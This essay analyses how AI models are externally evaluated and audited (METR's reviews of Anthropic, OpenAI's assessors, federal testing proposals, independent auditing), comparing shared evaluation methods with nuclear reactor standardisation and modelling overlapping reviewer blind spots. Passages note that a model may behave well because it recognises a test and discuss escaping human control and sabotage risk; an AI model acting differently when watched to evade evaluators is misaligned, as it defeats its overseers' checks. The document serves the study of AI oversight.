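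Because experts are scarce, the two companies may also rely on the same ones. METR now works with both, so if it misunderstands some kind of misalignment, it could make the same mistake at each. OpenAI uses four assessors, which reduces this risk if more than one of them examines the most important questions.

Individual review also takes time. METR published its misalignment review 97 days after the date of the models it covered. Anthropic issues a new risk report every three to six months, so a review can be nearly obsolete when it appears. Developers can save time by reusing an earlier assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic tried this in 2025, arguing that its assessment of two older models also applied to future ones within certain limits. Reuse saves time only if those limits are drawn correctly, as with a reference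 model under the EU's Code.

The results are also hard to compare. Anthropic called its risk "low" and OpenAI decided that a model fell short of its standards, but these findings don't show whose models are safer. METR tried to assess several developers together in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Comparison is easier when one assessor asks every company the same questions, though the companies may still provide different evidence. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

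A developer may also fit its argument to the conclusion it wants. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily when the company published its argument that the risk was low. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to find the risk acceptable, and terms such as "somewhat unlikely" leave plenty of room for judgement. The company also had Claude review the risk assessment, which is a weak check because the models being assessed were Anthropic's own. But Anthropic raised its risk rating and disclosed embarrassing mistakes, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to reassure people.

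Checking a developer's argument may not be enough, because the developer has chosen what to argue. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are often too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and companies could learn from one another's methods. This would reduce reliance on a few people's judgement, but it requires companies to release the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted in November.

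### Templates for safety cases

Lee and colleagues classify the claims, arguments and evidence in their safety-case templates. They say companies now use terms inconsistently, so two teams may mean different things by a "robustness claim". A shared vocabulary like theirs could make different companies' safety cases easier to compare, at least by showing a reviewer where two developers are making the same claim.

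They also provide patterns for common problems. One is for systems that have no agreed right answer to measure against. A developer might instead argue that a new system is no riskier than the one it replaces, and a reviewer would then need to ask whether the old system was a suitable baseline and whether the evidence compares the two fairly. Another pattern covers updates, which may undermine part of a safety case but not the rest. Lee and colleagues suggest keeping approved safety cases in a registry, where oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes between versions.

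A template could usefully require a developer to name the claims its conclusion most depends on and say what would make them false. Anthropic would then have had to state how much its "low" rating depended on the limits of its models' abilities, and METR would have known which evidence to examine first. Anthropic would still need its own tests for Model 2, and OpenAI would still need its own for GPT-6.2 Astra.

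It is not yet clear how well this would work for the most advanced models. Lee and colleagues test their approach on an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, whose dangers are easier to list than those of an agent that can hack computers. They also cite a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, which is closer to what Anthropic and OpenAI need.

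Like a shared test, a widely used template could lead every developer to overlook the same problems. A completed template could also make a poor argument look thorough. Reviewers should therefore be free to add claims and to reject a safety case that provides evidence in every section but doesn't adequately support its conclusion.

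## What the cases share, and where AI models differ from reactors

Five of the nine cases concern reactors and four concern AI.

| Case | What assessors or builders made common | Saving | Shared fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Reactor designs, built in series by one utility | About 8% of building cost per doubling (French and American data) | Pipe layouts prone to cracking | EDF's inspectors were looking for a different kind of crack |
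| United States | Certified design and acceptance criteria | AP1000's first review took half as long as the AP600's; Vogtle 4 needed 45% fewer inspection hours than Vogtle 3 | Criteria that were too detailed or too vague | Builders and inspectors tried to apply them |
| South Korea | One design line, and one buyer for the fleet | Costs reportedly halved | Cable with forged test reports in six reactors | Anonymous tip |
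| China | Two domestic models, after a varied start | Costs reportedly halved, perhaps mostly before the large series began | Possible flaw in the vessels of imported EPRs | The first Taishan reactor ran poorly |
| Britain | Little, because regulators shared findings but reviewed the EPR separately | A remedy that Finland had already adopted | Two control systems with a common origin | Finnish, British and French regulators each examined the design |
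| Harm benchmarks | Questions and scoring | No need to write new prompts and train new judges for each system | A plain test that left out attacks | MLCommons ran a second test that included them |
| Joint government tests | Datasets, software and guidance | Not measured | Faulty hacking puzzles | Evaluators read the transcripts |
| European Union | Review procedure, and comparison with a reference model | External evaluation of similar models | None known so far | – |
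| Anthropic and OpenAI | Little by design, though they share some assessors | Not measured | A misconfigured test environment behind four incidents at Anthropic | Anthropic searched its transcripts |

People usually found the shared fault by accident or by doing something other than the routine check. This is partly because a table like this leaves out the faults that routine checks catch, which engineers fix and nobody calls blind spots. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often routine checks fail, but they are decent evidence that repeating a check rarely exposes what it missed the first time.

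Only the American regulator has measured how much review work reuse can save, and its staff had already closely examined what they were reviewing. An assessor who accepts someone else's approval lacks that familiarity. None of the AI cases includes a comparable measurement.

### When variety pays

Each reactor programme also had to decide how many designs to try before settling on one. *Standardization, diversity and learning* (David and Rothwell, 1996) analyses this choice, which Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel describe as a trade-off between learning from different reactors and learning from similar ones. A country gets better at building a design by repeating it, but finds out nothing about the alternatives. It can instead try several and pick the best, but then it has to pay for a first attempt at each one.

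A small example shows when each approach is worthwhile. Suppose there are four designs, and the first unit of each will cost either 80 or 120, with equal odds. Nobody knows a design's cost until someone has built it. After that, its cost falls by 8% with each doubling of the number built. One country picks a design at random and keeps to it. Another builds one of each and then repeats the cheapest. The second country has a 15-in-16 chance of finding at least one design that costs 80, so the expected first-unit cost of the design it repeats is 82.5, compared with 100 for the first country.

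| Reactors in the programme | Expected total, one design | Expected total, four designs and then the cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 527 | 548 |
| 8 | 684 | 686 |
| 20 | 1,558 | 1,429 |

Trying a variety of designs is worthwhile in a long programme but not in a short one. The benefit is greater when the designs differ widely and when a brief trial reveals which is better. The example overstates how much a brief trial can reveal. A first unit shows what a design costs to build, but EDF needed more than twenty years to learn that its newer pipe layouts were prone to cracking. Rothwell advised China to consider running its varied reactors before choosing among them, which would have revealed some operating problems but probably not one that took so long to appear.

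American utilities built many different plants, but they had no common programme for choosing the best and repeating it, so this variety did not amount to experimentation. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel put the cost per kilowatt at €600 for Turkey Point 3, finished in 1972, and €8,500 for Shoreham in 1989, a 14-fold rise. Shoreham was an extreme case, but David and Rothwell also linked the steep rise in American costs to the lack of standard designs. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to this too, along with stricter regulation and more expensive labour and materials.

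The differences continued after construction. Lester and McCabe (1993) compared how well American and French reactors ran as their operators gained experience. American performance suffered considerably because the country used several types of reactor and had few sites with more than one reactor. France had fewer types and more sites with several reactors, so its standard designs explain only part of its advantage.

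Conesa (1997), in *Organizational Dynamics and the Evolutionary Dilemma between Diversity and Standardization*, explains that a programme needs to run many pilot projects before choosing a direction, and have the teams share their results, if it is to learn from variety. This is hard to arrange because teams whose projects lose may need compensation, and everyone would rather others paid for the experiments. Conesa nevertheless defends the American programme for a hypersonic space plane, which put all the main companies into one team. The field lacked basic data and test equipment that any design would have needed, so it made sense to produce these together.

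AI evaluation seems to be at a similar stage. Assessors have good reasons to keep trying different methods, because they have not settled how to test an agent, they have many more models to examine, and a new test costs far less than a new reactor. Conesa's argument also supports sharing the tools that every method needs, such as secure computers and software for running agents. But assessors must tell one another what they learn. Singapore found the errors in its mathematics scores because three institutes compared their work. Evaluators can learn little from evidence that a company has redacted.

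### How much another reviewer adds

Variety also reduces the risk that every reviewer misses the same fault. Reactor engineers have a simple way to estimate the effect, called the beta-factor model. It divides the probability that a component fails, Q, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable all the similar components at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect each one separately. If there are n components and any one of them would be enough, the chance that they all fail is approximately

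P = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

The formula also works for reviewers if Q is the chance that one of them misses a particular fault. Suppose Q is 0.2 and there are three reviewers. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the fault is 0.2³, or 0.008. If they all rely on one evaluation suite and its results alone determine what they find, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is 0.2. If 30% of the miss probability is shared, it is

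0.3 × 0.2 + (0.7 × 0.2)³ ≈ 0.063

which is nearly eight times the figure for independent reviewers. The next table extends the calculation to other numbers of reviewers.

| Reviewers | Independent | 30% shared | All rely on one suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.0% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6.0% | 20% |

When 30% of the risk is shared, a second reviewer is well worth having and a third adds a little. More reviewers than that make almost no difference, because they reduce only the separate part of the risk and the shared part stays at 6%. Keeping three reviewers and cutting the shared fraction to 10% would lower the risk to 2.6%, which no number of extra reviewers could achieve with the shared fraction at 30%.

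The formula assumes that all the reviewers are equally good, that a shared cause of misses affects all of them or none, and that their other misses are independent. Real overlaps can be partial, as when two of three institutes use the same hacking puzzles while the third writes its own.

Some faults are also harder to find than others, which makes reviewers miss the same ones even if they share no methods. Suppose half of all faults are easy, so that each reviewer misses 5% of them, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 35%. The average is still 20%. But three reviewers working separately will all miss

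(0.05³ + 0.35³) / 2 ≈ 2.2%

of the faults, compared with 0.8% if all faults were equally difficult.

The 30% in the example is illustrative, and nobody knows the real figure for AI. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of equipment that failed together. Reviewers leave no such record, because a fault they all miss appears in nobody's report. Agreement between reviewers is also a poor guide, since two who both pass a model may both be right. Knowing that they work for different organisations does not help much either, because they may still use the same public questions or the same automated judge.

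One way to measure the overlap is to plant known faults, for example by training models to misbehave in particular ways, and count how often two reviewers miss the same one. Suppose there are 30 planted faults and each reviewer misses 20% of them. Independent reviewers would both miss about 1.2 faults on average, compared with about 2.4 if 30% of each reviewer's misses had a shared cause. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. With 300 faults, the averages would be 12 and 24, which are much easier to tell apart, but the experiment would be expensive. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. EDF had better evidence for its new ultrasonic method because it could cut welds open and look for cracks, but nobody can yet examine a model's tendencies that directly.

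Reviewers who agree beforehand on what to test and how may all overlook the same danger. If they instead examine a model separately and then compare findings, as nuclear regulators do in a collaborative review, any one of them can still alert the others to a danger they missed.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them concern weapons, arms control or international agencies. A newer group, closest to the question here, looks at domestic safety regulation and is fairly optimistic that AI regulators can adapt proven methods. Across the literature, the main objections to the analogy are that AI is software, that it changes quickly, that private companies control it, that governments struggle to monitor it, and that countries do not agree on its risks.

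Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The objection about private companies is weaker for power stations than for weapons, because private firms built most American reactors. Each of the other differences affects some parts of the reactor evidence more than others.

Building a second reactor takes years, and the workers get better with practice. Copying a trained model takes very little work, so getting better at it would save almost nothing. French, Korean and Chinese reactor construction costs are therefore nearly useless for predicting how much a standard AI test would save.

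Shared faults are a bigger problem for software than for reactors. Reactors of one design can differ, as EDF found at Cattenom, but exact copies of an AI model have the same flaws. But testers need only one copy to study those flaws, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can replace every copy quickly, whereas EDF needed years to replace its pipes. The developer loses this control if it publishes the model's weights, a step that Hatz notes has no direct nuclear parallel. Even exact copies can behave differently once customers give them different tools and instructions.

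A reactor may run for decades, but a leading AI model may have a successor within months. A fault that emerges slowly has less time to spread while any one model is in use, but assessors also have less time to learn from that use. They also have to work much faster than nuclear regulators do.

Evaluation suites can last much longer than models. If assessors apply the same suite to fifty models in succession, the suite resembles a standard reactor design more than any of the models does. A weakness in the suite could affect all fifty assessments, and releasing a new model would not fix it.

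EDF did not expect stress corrosion, but its engineers could calculate what would happen if the pipes broke. Cantero and colleagues describe nuclear testing as an objective way to show compliance with specific requirements, in an industry with mature technology. AI assessors often have no such requirements to test against. They can count how many hacking tasks a model completes, but they have no agreed way to calculate how close it is to escaping human control. Standard tests therefore work better for familiar abilities than for dangers that nobody has yet described well.

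An AI model may behave well because it recognises a test, whereas a weld has the same crack whether or not an inspector is present. In the beta-factor model, this recognition is a shared cause of failure. If a model recognises any test that cuts off its internet access, every reviewer who cuts it off may miss the same behaviour, even if they have never spoken to one another. The fraction of failures due to shared causes could also rise as models improve, with no change in the reviewers. The Korean cable scandal is a partial nuclear parallel, but there people, not the cables, responded to the test, by rewriting the results.

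The regulator's work was a tiny part of the cost of the Vogtle nuclear plant, so the main financial reason to standardise reactors was to save on construction. For AI, the possible saving is in the assessment itself. Automated tests are cheap to rerun, so accepting someone else's score saves little. Reusing experts' work would save more, but second opinions are most likely to differ on the questions that need expert judgement. Saving money is therefore a weaker reason to accept a single assessment of an AI model than to build a single reactor design.

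Some of the five reactor programmes also built on others. France and South Korea both began with American designs, and China drew heavily on France's. The evidence that repetition works in several countries is therefore less independent than it looks, as is agreement among connected reviewers.

### Federal evaluation before release

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a US law that would require government evaluation of the most capable models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines the proposal clause by clause. (This is not the Khan who studied harm benchmarks.) The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing institute, would evaluate each model before release once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend safeguards but could not block the release. If CAISI missed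 a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

Other American plans differ mainly in what happens after a bad result. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed testing modelled on aviation, with a government power to block or reverse releases. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block, along with a legal duty of care for AI companies. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles in October that included a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three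 Years* (2026).

Under OpenAI's plan, all the leading developers would have to undergo evaluation, and CAISI's methods and the standards for annual audits would be the same for each of them. Individual review would cover the safeguards for each model's intended use and any further testing by outside experts. Developers would decide for themselves whether to release a model, and would publish CAISI's findings with their response.

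The deadline is the weakest part. If licence amendments at Vogtle had been approved automatically after 180 days without a decision from the American nuclear regulator, up to 37% of them could have gone ahead before it finished reviewing them. Its staff would no doubt have worked faster under such a rule, but hurried reviews are also a risk. Khan points out that the rule would be least effective when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. An extension is a better default because a short delay is easier to reverse than a harmful release.

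Much would depend on CAISI's capacity. Khan says the House draft implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, and expects experts and secure facilities to be harder to obtain than computing power. There are only about five leading developers, so government staff could perhaps assess them directly. Khan thinks this could be faster and more independent than OpenAI's plan to build a network of certified private assessors for regular technical reviews. But if one government team replaced all the others, no other team would be there to catch what it missed. OpenAI's plan partly avoids this danger by letting developers use other evaluators as well. A law could go further and require a second team to examine the most dangerous abilities with its own methods.

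It also matters who those methods come from. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on measuring how much AI is speeding up its own development, and developers would supply some of the measurements. Khan warns that whoever defines such a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. Some cooperation is unavoidable, because developers employ many of the people who understand the models. The Korean case suggests that outside assessors should send their findings straight to the government, so that a company cannot alter or withhold them. OpenAI's plan partly includes this safeguard.

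OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. It says states have already tested the main ideas and Congress should now adopt them nationally, much as a country might try several reactors and then choose one. But the trial has been short. Khan notes that California's law is already in force, while CAISI's measurement methods do not yet exist. Removing the state rules before the federal ones work would end the variety of approaches before anyone had learned much from it, and could leave a period with no working rules.

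If a government could block releases, a standard test would matter more. Harm scores depend heavily on the choice of scorer, so it would be unwise to ban or approve a model based on a single score. A government could more reasonably block a model after testers had shown it doing something dangerous and others had checked the result. A good score on the standard test should not be enough for approval.

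### Separate bodies for specifying and testing

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, responds to a plan that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July. He proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily. That is close to the 20 working days deemed enough for most tests in the EU's Code, but it leaves little time to deal with an unexpected finding.

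Nguyen and colleagues worry that companies would be funding their own examiners. They propose three separate functions:

- **Specifications:** people funded only by money from outside the industry would define what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- **Shared equipment:** AI companies would pay for common testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons.
- **Evaluation:** institutions with a record of serving the public interest would test the models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing a security research institute such as RAND with a civil-rights group.

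This would standardise the definitions and tools but leave evaluators to examine each model. The Korean scandal is a strong argument for keeping these roles apart, because the company that bought the cable also helped decide how the cable's test results would look. Common definitions would also make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient scorer.

Even with separate budgets, evaluators' tests are not independent if they all use the same equipment. One mistake can then affect every test, as the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's four incidents did on a smaller scale. Evaluators should therefore repeat some important tests on equipment they have set up themselves, which would also help them notice when a result depends on the shared tools.

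Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on a particular day. This suits products that change every few months. But a process can remain certified after the assumptions behind it stop holding, as EDF learned when the inspection method it had qualified for fatigue cracks missed stress corrosion. Even when the process is certified, the latest model still needs direct tests, preferably including some the company does not expect.

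They also want companies to commit both money and access for several years, including access to models the companies use only internally. METR and OpenAI's assessors currently depend on agreements with the companies, so a longer commitment would make it harder for a company to withdraw access after a critical report.

### Independent auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving more to the individual assessor. Independent auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and would examine the whole company as well as its models. All audits would follow a standard process and report structure, but the auditor would choose the methods and measures and could change the scope when problems emerged.

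Each report would also state one of four assurance levels. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for leading developers generally and the second-lowest for the companies closest to the state of the art.

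These levels would show readers how much the auditor could verify, which METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest is important. A buyer could still mistake a high level for evidence that the company was safe, when it would mean only that the auditor was confident in the findings. The levels also would not show whether two auditors were likely to miss the same thing.

Audit findings would expire when their main assumptions no longer held. For example, a finding that a model posed little risk because it lacked certain abilities would lapse when a stronger version arrived. Brundage and colleagues call for "living assessments, not stale PDFs", combining occasional deep reviews with extra reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring in between. This suits AI better than a nuclear certification lasting decades, though someone has to notice when an assumption has failed.

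Some audit work could follow much more detailed common rules. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It finds that such systems work less well when leadership, requirements, verification or enforcement is weak. Its strictest option for AI combines common standards with inspections and government attempts to break in.

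Protecting a model from theft is easier to standardise than judging its behaviour, because thieves may try the same methods on any developer. Hatz describes a similar division in the research on domestic regulation. Private auditors could handle governance and security under public supervision, while public bodies evaluate the most dangerous abilities themselves. Government experts, who are scarce, would then not have to check routine controls.

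The main difficulty with auditing is finding enough qualified people who are independent of the companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and new ways to pay auditors. They also want an accreditation programme and a body that can discipline auditors. Several of them work for organisations that already assess AI developers, so they know the practical problems but may also benefit from more demand for audits.

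Accreditation could make auditors more alike if it taught them all the same methods. The supervisory body could guard against this by occasionally assigning two auditors to the same claim and keeping their work separate until both had finished. It could also plant known faults in test models and, over several years, record which faults both auditors missed. Those records would give the first useful estimate of how much auditors' blind spots overlap.
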